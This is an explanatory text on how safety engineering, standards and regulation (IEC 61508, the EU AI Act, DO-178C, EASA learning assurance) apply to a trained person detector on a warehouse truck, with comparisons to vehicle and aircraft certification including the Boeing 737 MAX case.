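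A *systematic failure* results from a mistake, for example in the requirements, the design or the code. If a programmer types "greater than" instead of "less than", every copy of the program will fail whenever that comparison affects the result. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian republication of an international technical report on AI and functional safety, defines a systematic failure as one with a deterministic link to its cause, which only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or similar factors can remove.

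According to IEC, engineers cannot in general put a probability on systematic failures. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes development techniques, which become stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises. A developer who meets all the requirements may claim that the function achieves its target failure rate. When a company says its conventional software is good enough for a SIL 2 function, it usually means that its engineers followed the SIL 2 requirements, not that anyone has measured a failure rate of one in a million per hour. This convention rests on experience and judgement, and, as Graydon and Holloway pointed out, there is little evidence that such lists of techniques work.

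### Which kind of failure is a model's wrong output?

By this definition, a wrong output from the truck's detector is a systematic failure. The developers froze the parameters before installing the model, so the same picture gets the same answer every time. No part has broken, and the error will remain until somebody retrains or redesigns the model. Every truck in the fleet also has the same blind spot. (A memory fault that changes a parameter is a random hardware failure, and engineers already have methods for those.)

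In the warehouse, however, the detector's misses look random, because nobody controls which pictures the camera will take. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, AI models are often deterministic even though their outputs seem probabilistic, and using them in complex environments creates a type of uncertainty that current functional safety assessments do not cover. The car industry has a separate standard for a similar problem, ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but whose performance is too limited for the situation.

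The choice of category decides what evidence an assessor should accept. If misses were random, as relay failures are, the maker could measure their rate and reduce it by fitting a second detector. If each detector misses one person in a thousand, two independent detectors would both miss the same person only once in a million. But two copies of one model given the same picture will still miss one person in a thousand, because they make the same mistakes. FAA guidance addresses this by defining a single failure to include any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent.

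If misses are systematic, the maker should follow the prescribed techniques, but many of these don't fit a trained model. The technical report checks each item in IEC 61508's software tables. Most techniques work for the program that runs the model, but coding standards are very difficult to apply to the model itself, and formal verification of a whole AI system is hardly possible.

The same report, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which developers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. According to the report, deep learning models, such as the truck's detector, are likely to fall into Class II or III.

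A developer who cannot meet all the requirements cannot use the convention that allows a failure rate to be claimed on the basis of good development. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, says developers will have to fill this gap with other safety arguments.

The most defensible approach is to classify a wrong output as systematic but still measure how often it happens. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes a statistical evaluation of this kind. Testers can calculate a confidence interval for the maximum error, but not a hard upper limit, and only if the test data are similar enough to the data in real use. The text also suggests adding examples of rare but dangerous events, so that each appears in proportion to its risk. For the truck, that would mean many more kneeling workers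 than anyone sees in a normal shift.

As well as measurements, the maker needs evidence of rigorous development, including how the developers chose and labelled the training pictures, because many of a model's design errors start there.

### The truck's stopping function

ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, has five *performance levels*, from a to e. Engineers choose one by answering three questions, each with two possible answers. For the hazard of the truck driving towards a person it has not detected, they might answer as follows.

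| Question | Answer for the truck | Level if they gave the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the injury slight or serious? | Serious: a loaded truck can permanently damage a foot, or kill somebody by pinning them against a rack | b |
| Are people exposed seldom or often? | Often: they walk in the aisles throughout every shift | c |
| Can people avoid the harm? | Yes, in many cases: at two metres per second, most people who notice the truck can step aside | e |

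These answers give level d, which covers the same range of failure rates as SIL 2, so the stopping function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The limit is set per hour because the truck meets people many times a day.

The third answer is the easiest to dispute. If workers wear ear defenders and carry boxes that block their view, an assessor could reasonably decide that they can hardly ever avoid the truck. The function would then need level e, equivalent to SIL 3, and its permitted failure rate would be ten times lower.

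The standard for driverless trucks supports level d. *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a white paper from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, reports that the 2020 edition sets a minimum performance level for each of 27 safety functions, and requires level d for both detecting people and controlling the brakes. The earlier European standard only required the detector to generate a signal that enabled the truck to stop. The newer one requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts or load touch a stationary person, so an assessor has to examine everything from the camera to the brakes. The newer standard does not cover people who step sideways into the truck's path, so the maker still has to address the warehouse workers' objection about side aisles.

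A truck that runs 4,000 hours a year at the SIL 2 limit would average one dangerous failure every 250 years, and a fleet of a hundred would average one every two and a half years. The detector can use only part of that allowance, because failures of the camera, controller and brakes also count towards it.

In the safety case's test, the detector failed to report the person in time in two of 2,000 recorded approaches, or one in a thousand. If the truck approaches ten people an hour, the detector will fail about once every hundred hours, which is 10,000 times the rate SIL 2 allows. The maker cannot reduce this figure by arguing that most people will step aside, because the engineers already counted on that when they chose level d over level e.

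The current edition of the truck standard, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), refers to detailed standards for light-beam detectors and laser scanners, but to none for vision-based devices such as cameras. IEC's separate specification for those devices, *Safety of machinery* (2022), is not among the truck standard's required references. A maker who relies on the camera alone therefore knows what level the detector must reach, but has to work out with the assessor what would count as reaching it.

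The maker could instead use a laser scanner certified to level d for the emergency stop, and use the camera only to slow the truck earlier. The camera's misses would no longer count against the SIL 2 limit if the scanner and brakes can prevent a collision without the camera.

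## What the law requires before release, and who checks

Whether the truck's maker may do the assessment itself or must use an independent assessor depends on the product and the country. The European Union's main law on trained models is the AI Act of 2024. Legislators amended it in July 2026, before its requirements for safety-related systems began to apply.

### How a system becomes high-risk

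The AI Act applies these requirements only to *high-risk* systems. Unlike the safety integrity levels, this category has no grades, so every system in it must meet much the same requirements. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

One route to the high-risk category covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* sets out two conditions. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside organisation, called a *notified body*, decides whether the product meets the legal requirements. A system whose failure could kill somebody may therefore fall outside the category if the law covering the product doesn't require an outside assessment.

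The other route is a list of uses in Annex III. It includes safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A *provider*, the company that develops a system or markets it as its own, can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasons and register the system, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

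The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists a model that adjusts traffic lights and an AI pressure sensor in a drinking water network as examples of high-risk systems. It does not class as high-risk a model that forecasts electricity demand or a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance, because separate safety systems keep working if the tool fails. Safety engineers also give credit for other layers of protection, but they ask for evidence that the layers are independent.

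The examples for electricity grids are harder to reconcile. The Commission treats anomaly detection as high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution or shutdown, but not if a human operator checks its findings. Many real tools would fit both descriptions. The Commission also excludes a model that forecasts grid imbalances because it sees no direct link between the model and harm, though it accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability.

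The meaning of "safety component" is therefore important, and the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines it more closely. A component qualifies if its intended purpose, which the provider decides, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or other non-safety purposes doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

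The truck's detector is clearly a safety component if it triggers the emergency stop. Its status is less clear if a certified laser scanner triggers the stop and the camera only slows the truck earlier. The maker could describe the camera's purpose as smoother braking, and the camera's failure to detect a person would endanger no one as long as the scanner works. So an arrangement that engineers would choose for safety might also take the model out of the high-risk category.

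### What Articles 9 to 15 require

The European Commission's *Article 9* contains the requirement closest to established safety engineering, which is that the provider run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the remaining risks and give users information and, where appropriate, training. Companies that already run a risk process under another EU law may combine the two.

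"As far as technically feasible" appears stricter than the British ALARP formula, which lets a company refuse a measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably address through design, development or technical information.

The provider must also test the system before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined in advance. This prevents the provider from choosing a pass mark to fit the results.

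Articles 10 to 15 cover data, records, information, human oversight and performance. Each has a rough counterpart in the truck's safety case.

| Requirement | Counterpart in the truck's safety case | What the provider still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9: risk management | The hazard analysis, and Claim 1, that the risk of hitting a person is acceptably low | How low is acceptable |
| Article 10: data | Claim 3b, that the recordings match the warehouse | How close the match must be |
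| Articles 11 and 12: technical documentation and automatic logs | Test reports, design records and data from service | How the records support a conclusion about safety |
| Article 13: information for users | The context and assumptions, such as marked aisles and a dry floor | Which limits users need to know |
| Article 14: human oversight | Any claim that relies on a person stepping in | Whether that person can act in time |
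| Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Claim 3a, the test results, and any claims about back-up systems | What level of performance is appropriate |

Article 10 goes further than most older standards. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The provider must also take account of the setting in which people will use the system. An assessor could therefore object on legal grounds to a data set that includes no kneeling workers, but would find little to cite in a conventional software standard. Article 10 doesn't say how to measure whether data are representative, and it doesn't strengthen the inference from the recordings to the warehouse.

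Article 14's requirement for human oversight is difficult to apply to the truck. The truck takes a second and a half to cover the last three metres before it must start braking, which is too little time for a supervisor to notice that the detector has missed a worker and intervene. Human oversight can still mean an emergency stop button, or a manager with the authority to withdraw a truck after a near miss, but neither would protect the first worker the detector fails to recognise.

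### No number and no argument

Article 9 requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". It sets no numerical threshold and doesn't specify who makes this judgment, though in practice the provider makes it first. *Recital 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) is no more specific about performance and calls for an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

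Suppose the truck's maker decides before testing that the detector must report a person in time in at least 99.9 percent of approaches. The detector missed two people in 2,000, so it passes, even though its failure rate is 10,000 times the limit for SIL 2. An assessor could object that the threshold is not appropriate to the intended purpose, but would have to find the reason in functional safety standards, because the AI Act doesn't contain one.

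The AI Act covers both water pressure control and recruitment software, so no single failure rate would make sense for it. Like older product laws, which tend to leave the numbers to technical standards, it relies on standards for this detail, but they are late. EU law can be more specific when it deals with one kind of machine. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation.

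The Act also doesn't require an explicit argument that the system is safe. Under Article 11, the technical documentation must demonstrate that the system complies with the Act's requirements. A provider could assemble every required document without explaining why two misses in 2,000 are acceptable in a warehouse where people work. The provider may organise the same material as a safety case, and a careful provider probably would, since it has to justify its thresholds anyway.

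### Who assesses the system in the EU

For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own system. The European Commission's *Article 43* calls this "internal control", and it involves no notified body. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, then declares that the system conforms. A model that regulates a city's water pressure can therefore go into service without any outside check under the AI Act, although a water regulator may have its own rules. The Commission can later require notified bodies for these uses, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether enough notified bodies are available.

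For AI in most regulated products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and that assessment also covers the AI requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment by a notified body if it has applied *harmonised standards*, which are European standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting a law. The EU AI Act keeps this option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied recognised standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements in Articles 8 to 15. A product that counts as high-risk because its law provides for third-party assessment can therefore reach the market without that assessment.

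### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Parliament passed the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It came into force on 27 July 2026 (ERTICO, *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*), six days before the requirements for critical infrastructure were due to apply.

Those requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, the date was delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers whole product lines. If a company sells one unit of a critical-infrastructure system in November 2027, it can keep selling identical units after the deadline without meeting the requirements. Only systems intended for public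 authorities have a final compliance date, 2 August 2030.

The European Parliament and Council moved the EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers the truck, from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already contained the laws on aircraft, cars and railways. Articles 9 to 15 don't apply directly to products in Section B. For machinery, the Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, detailed rules that the legislators have empowered it to adopt. The requirements must reflect Articles 8 to 15 and the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

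The reasons for simplifying the AI Act are partly practical. Standards and national authorities were not ready, and the legislators concluded that keeping the original dates would have raised costs without good reason. They also wanted to spare machinery manufacturers from complying with two overlapping laws, and they committed the Commission to a level of protection consistent with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as helping companies while leaving the Act's main provisions in place.

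*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) sets out the European Trade Union Confederation's objections to the treatment of machinery. It describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but nobody can establish afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Ståhl and Romani fear that the Commission's version of the requirements will be weaker than the original. They add that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one.

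Part of their objection is overstated. They describe machinery as in limbo until August 2028, but the AI Act's requirements had never applied to it, and under the new timetable for regulated products they would not have started until that same day. They also write that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. It has nothing like the AI Act's Article 10 on data, but it requires some autonomous machines to record data about safety-related decisions, which would help investigators in their forklift example.

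Their stronger point is that the AI Act already let companies avoid duplicate work. The Omnibus's recitals support this by listing three articles that allow manufacturers to include AI risks in their existing procedures. Manufacturers now have to wait for the European Commission to write requirements that the AI Act already set out, and workers have to trust that it will carry all of them over on time. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk and has since published them in draft.

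Raposo (2026), by contrast, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she criticises the Omnibus changes as "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly provide extra time.

The truck's maker will also have to comply with the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. It requires a notified body, an outside assessor, to check safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The developers trained the truck's detector on data but froze it before installation, so it isn't obvious that it counts as self-evolving. If it doesn't, the detector may avoid that check, and the new AI requirements may not apply to it either, because they cover only systems that meet the AI Act's definition of high-risk, including the condition about third-party assessment.

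### Pre-deployment testing in the US government

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. The nearest federal counterpart is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 to instruct government agencies on their own use of AI. The memorandum defines AI as *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that AI is high-impact when used for safety-critical functions of dams, power grids, traffic control and water systems, or to move robots around people.

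Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place for high-impact AI, and must stop using any system that doesn't comply. Before deployment, an agency has to test the system in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use, and prepare a plan to reduce the risks. If the supplier won't share the model or its data, the agency can send its own inputs to the system and study the outputs, or give the supplier test data and ask for the results. The agency also has to write an impact assessment, which someone there who didn't work on the system must review. After deployment, it has to monitor the system, train its operators and make sure they can intervene.

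The memorandum's requirements only partly match those of a safety case. They include evidence, a named person who accepts the risk and some independent review, but not a failure rate or a structured argument. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Small pilot projects can also be exempt.

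These rules are narrow. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the Hoover Dam, would have to test a model that controlled the dam's gates, but a private utility using the same model on its own dam would not. The maker of a warehouse truck would also be exempt unless the government wanted to use the truck. The rules don't cover national security systems at all.

### Who checks vehicles and aircraft

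Older safety laws offer several other ways of dividing the checking between manufacturer and government. (American medical device reviewers and British nuclear inspectors also examine the developer's evidence themselves.)

| Product | Who decides that it may be used |
|---|---|
| Cars in the United States | The manufacturer |
| Cars with automated driving under UNECE rules | A national approval authority |
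| Self-driving vehicles under Britain's new law | An approval authority, then the transport secretary |
| Airliners in the United States | The Federal Aviation Administration, relying partly on the manufacturer's own employees |

American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and can then sell them without prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration enforces the standards afterwards by buying and testing vehicles, investigating defects and ordering recalls. This works fairly well for brakes, because the standard states the required result and anybody with a test track can check it. But the federal standards were written for vehicles with human drivers and don't measure how well a computer drives. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully certify a self-driving car without having shown that it can recognise a pedestrian. Some states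 fill part of this gap. California, for example, requires companies to get a permit before they test or deploy driverless cars on public roads.

Most other large car markets use *type approval*, in which an authority examines a vehicle design before anyone may sell it. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the agreement under which many countries recognise one another's approvals. Its Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. The approval authority, or a testing organisation working for it, carries out driving tests and audits the manufacturer's safety analysis and safety management procedures. The audit is necessary because track tests can include only a small share of the situations a car will meet. In January 2026 a UNECE working party endorsed a draft regulation for automated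 driving in general and submitted it for a vote that June. The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must also authorise a vehicle as self-driving after type approval, which means deciding that it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A named company is then responsible for how the vehicle drives, and can commit a criminal offence by giving the authorities false or misleading safety information. As of June 2025, the government planned to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

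"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver, because that average includes people who are drunk or asleep. Someone will still have to turn the standard into a number before a developer can test against it.

### Delegated checking and the Boeing 737 MAX

An American airliner needs an FAA certificate before it can carry passengers, but the agency doesn't examine all the evidence itself. It authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. They know the design far better than an outsider could, and the FAA could hardly recruit enough specialists to replace them, but the company whose work they check pays their salaries.

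In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On each flight, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS was conventional software and did what its specification required, but the specification was wrong, so this was a failure of validation.

Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. This classification also meant that Boeing needed less evidence, since the rule that no single failure may cause a disaster applies only to catastrophic conditions. During development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as originally planned, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change.

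In 2020 a House of Representatives committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements.

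The crashes show how delegation can fail. The people with the best information had reasons not to pass it on, and those with the authority to refuse a certificate didn't know what to ask for. This doesn't mean delegation is always worse than direct government review. The FAA used delegation throughout the decades in which airliners became extremely safe, and the committee also found serious faults in the agency's own oversight.

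In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and to review a manufacturer's assumptions about human reactions before delegating certain checks on critical design features. The FAA still delegates work to manufacturers. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a task the agency had taken back after the crashes and later production problems.

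The truck's level d, like Boeing's hazard class, depends on an assumption about how people will react, in this case that most will step aside. If the maker also assesses the truck, perhaps nobody outside the company will ever question that assumption.

### What an outside assessor needs

An independent assessor has less reason to accept a convenient assumption, but one whom the maker chooses and pays is not wholly independent. An assessor's independence is also of little use if the assessor is not competent. The European Parliament and Council tried to ensure competence by requiring notified bodies to apply for designation to assess particular kinds of AI, with separate codes for systems that process images, text or sound. Bodies that already assess regulated products have until January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. The codes show which technologies a body may assess, but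 there is still no settled method for assessing them. If machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have as little contact as the National Academies committee found, few organisations will have staff who understand both fields.

The market for third-party AI assurance outside these legal schemes is even less settled. In September 2025 the British government published a plan to develop it, citing skills shortages, uncertain quality and poor access to information as obstacles.

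Access to the developers' records is particularly important when assessing a trained model. An assessor who receives only the finished truck can drive it at dummies and count how often it fails to detect them. But the assessor can't tell whether the same ten workers appear in both the training pictures and the test recordings, or whether the developers discarded recordings on which the model performed badly. Checking this requires records of how the developers collected, labelled and divided the data.

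## From written requirements to a trained model

Developers of airliner software keep detailed records for outsiders to check, most of which link a piece of code to the requirement that made it necessary. The developers of the truck's detector couldn't keep such records, because nobody wrote the rules the detector uses to recognise a person. They can instead record how they chose the data, trained the model and measured the result. The aviation industry has spent several years working out what those records should contain.

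### From requirement to code under DO-178C

*Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) describes a process that starts with a hazard analysis, which determines the software's development assurance level. The developers then have to meet the DO-178C objectives for that level.

Suppose an aircraft has to warn its pilots when they are about to land with the wheels up. The developers restate this requirement in increasing detail until a programmer has nothing left to decide.

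| Stage | What the developers write |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The aircraft warns the crew if it is about to land with any wheel not locked down |
| High-level software requirement | The software turns on the warning when height is below 800 feet and any wheel is not locked down |
| Low-level software requirement | If *height* is less than 800 and *locked* is false, set *warning* to true |
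| Code | The line that does this |

Reviewers trace the links between stages in both directions, looking for requirements without code and code without requirements. Because the 800-foot figure is written down, they can also dispute it.

Testers then write tests from the requirements, not from the code. They might simulate a height of 790 feet with the wheels up, then 810 feet, then a faulty height sensor that reports a negative number. A tool measures *structural coverage*, the share of the code's structure that the tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage*, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The wheel warning has two conditions, height and locking, and three tests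 meet this requirement: low and unlocked, high and unlocked, low and locked.

Structural coverage is mainly a check on the requirements and tests. If a programmer left in a line that silences the warning during maintenance, no test based on the requirements would run that line, and the coverage measurement would show that it had not been run. The developers would have to delete the line, or write the missing requirement and test it. This works because a conventional program's behaviour is written in its statements and branches, so if a behaviour is untested, there is usually some code that no test has run.

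### Full coverage of a very small network

A toy version of the truck's detector shows why this doesn't work for a trained model. Suppose that earlier software reduces each picture to two numbers between 0 and 1: *y*, the amount of yellow, and *h*, the height of the tallest upright shape. The network calculates

a = max(0, 4y − 1)

b = max(0, h − 0.5)

score = a + b − 1

and reports a person if the score is above zero. Training chose the numbers in these formulas. Call this the yellow network, because yellow counts for much more than height. Another round of training, on different pictures, might have produced a height network, with a = max(0, y − 0.5) and b = max(0, 4h − 1). The program is the same in both cases, and only the parameters differ.

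| Picture | y | h | Yellow network's score | Height network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing worker in a yellow vest | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Empty aisle | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Standing visitor in a dark coat | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.6 (missed) | 1.6 |
| Kneeling worker in a yellow vest | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.4 (missed) |

If the testers use only the standing worker and the empty aisle, the two tests run every statement and produce both outcomes of the decision. Because the decision has a single condition, they also meet the level A coverage criterion. Both networks pass with identical scores, but one would drive the truck into a visitor and the other into a kneeling worker.

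Large networks have the same problem. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage. Coverage remains useful for the program that runs the network, which could contain leftover code like any other program.

Traceability fails for a related reason. A reviewer could trace the formula for *a* to a requirement to run a network, but no requirement explains why yellow has a weight of 4. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the problem partly to networks not being deterministic, but a network is deterministic once its weights are frozen. The paper also quotes a better explanation from a European study of neural networks in aviation, which is that the link between requirements and implementation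 is "statistical rather than deterministic".

### Learning assurance, stage by stage

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, calls its approach *learning assurance*. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's definition, which covers the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough, and be sufficiently robust.

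Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests going up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. The truck's developers would go through roughly the following stages.

The model's developers begin with the operational design domain. "Marked aisles, a dry floor and adults on foot" was enough for the safety case's context, but the developers need measurable parameters, such as distance, light level, posture, clothing, viewing angle and how much of the person is hidden. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that this domain contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into boxes and checking the data in each. Each added parameter multiplies the number of boxes. Dividing each of the six parameters above into five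 ranges gives 5⁶, or 15,625, boxes. The 2,000 recorded approaches in the truck's safety case would leave at least 13,625 of them empty.

Some empty boxes won't matter, because the combination they represent either never occurs or is similar to neighbouring ones. A missing parameter is more dangerous. If nobody lists posture as a parameter, for example, the developers can fill every box without filming a kneeling worker.

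Next, the developers write data requirements. They might demand pictures of at least fifty people in each posture, from every camera height in the fleet, with two people labelling each picture separately. An assessor can check whether the data meet these requirements, but can't check a requirement like "detect every person". The figure of fifty is still a judgement that the developers would have to defend.

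The developers then divide the data into three sets. They use training pictures to set the model's parameters, validation pictures to choose between versions of the model, and test pictures to measure the final version. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that its proposed rules require these data sets to be independent. Separate files aren't necessarily independent, because neighbouring frames from one video are almost the same picture, and a model can partly memorise ten workers who appear throughout the recordings. The truck's developers should therefore divide the recordings by person and by shift, and keep the test set away from the people who tune the model. If those people keep adjusting the model after seeing its test score, they gradually fit it to the test pictures.

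During training, developers record the data, settings, software and random starting values that produced each version of the model. An investigator can use these records to reconstruct the model after an accident, but not to explain why any parameter has its value.

*Generalisation* is how well the model performs on pictures it wasn't trained on, and EASA wants a quantified bound on it. One standard result concerns a model that training selects from M possible models using n independent pictures. With probability at least 1 − δ,

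true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

provided that pictures in use come from the same mix as those in training. A modest network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. With 100,000 training pictures, the square root comes to about 10.5. The formula therefore guarantees that the error rate is at most about 1,050 percentage points above the training error rate, which is no use to anyone. Researchers have found much tighter bounds, and an EASA research project called MLEAP looked for practical ones, but developers still depend heavily on the error rate they measure on separate test pictures.

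*Robustness* means that small disturbances don't change the model's answer and that it still behaves acceptably in adverse conditions. The developers can add dust, motion blur or flickering light to pictures that the detector gets right, and count how many people it now misses. They can also retrain the model from different random starting values. If the new model misses different people, the training process isn't stable, and the test results for one version are weaker evidence about the next.

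Lastly, developers check the model in the truck. They trained it on powerful computers and may have to round its parameters to fit the truck's small one. The truck's camera software may also crop or brighten pictures differently. Developers therefore need to repeat the tests on the hardware and software the truck will use. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that, under EASA's approach, any later change to that hardware or software requires an analysis of which evidence still holds.

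Together, these records would greatly strengthen Claim 3b in the truck's safety case, that the people and conditions in the recordings match those in the warehouse, because an assessor could use them to find the duplicated workers and the missing postures. But they can't show that the list of parameters is complete. There is also little official help with the details. Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives but no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them.

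### Four versions of the same idea

EASA published its main guidance as a "concept paper" in March 2024. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has been writing a standard called both ED-324 and ARP6983. It uses the same W-shaped process and much of the same vocabulary as EASA's guidance.

AMLAS, which the University of York published in 2021, is the method used for the SMIRK safety case and isn't specific to aviation. Its six stages run from defining the model's role in the system to deployment, and each has a template for part of a safety argument. The car industry's equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification from 2024. It builds on the existing car standards for malfunctions and for performance limits, and requires developers to argue that the trained component is safe enough.

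| | EASA's guidance | ED-324/ARP6983 | AMLAS | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Aviation | Aviation | Autonomous systems in general | Road vehicles |
| Status | Guidance, with formal rules proposed | Draft | Published 2021 | Published 2024 |
| What developers produce | Evidence for a set of objectives | Evidence for a set of objectives | A safety argument with evidence | A safety argument with evidence |
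| Highest criticality | Level C at first | Level C | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

All four cover data, training, verification and deployment. They differ mainly in who has to justify the conclusion. The aviation documents leave a committee or regulator to decide which objectives are enough, as DO-178C does, while AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 require the developer to explain why the evidence supports the claim. For the truck, an explicit argument from the developer seems safer if a competent assessor reviews it, because no committee yet has the experience to decide which activities are enough.

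The aviation committee dealt with its lack of experience by restricting what the standard covers. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, describes a draft limited to *offline supervised learning*, in which developers train the model on labelled examples and freeze it before use. The draft also excludes anything above software level C and leaves security and human factors to other work. Level B, the next level up, covers failures that could kill a few people, so the standard would not cover an aircraft system whose failure had the same consequences as a failure of the truck's emergency stop. MAA (2025), the British military aviation regulator, similarly recommends that early projects freeze their models and use methods such as supervised learning.

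The presentation treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, but also equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds. "Correct" must therefore mean that the model makes few enough mistakes to meet those thresholds, which someone still has to set.

Agreement has been slow. A ballot that closed in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A companion report of worked examples has slipped from spring 2026 to June 2027, so the first users of the standard may have to work without them.

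Rail is further behind. EN 50716 is the European standard for railway software, and iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces part of an April 2026 draft amendment on AI. The amendment adds guidance but no new technical requirements, and much of it concerns AI tools that help people write software. For trained models inside the railway system itself, the draft lists four challenges that neither existing techniques nor those in development can be relied on to solve. These are getting sufficiently complete and accurate training data, verifying software whose structure developers can't analyse, validating that the model has learned the right function, and dealing with deliberate attacks and with models that learn correlations instead of causes. The aviation documents set objectives for most of these problems, but that doesn't mean the problems are solved.

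### What EASA and the FAA are doing

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules that will apply the AI Act's requirements to aviation. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical these systems may be, and would not allow safety-related ones to keep learning while in service.

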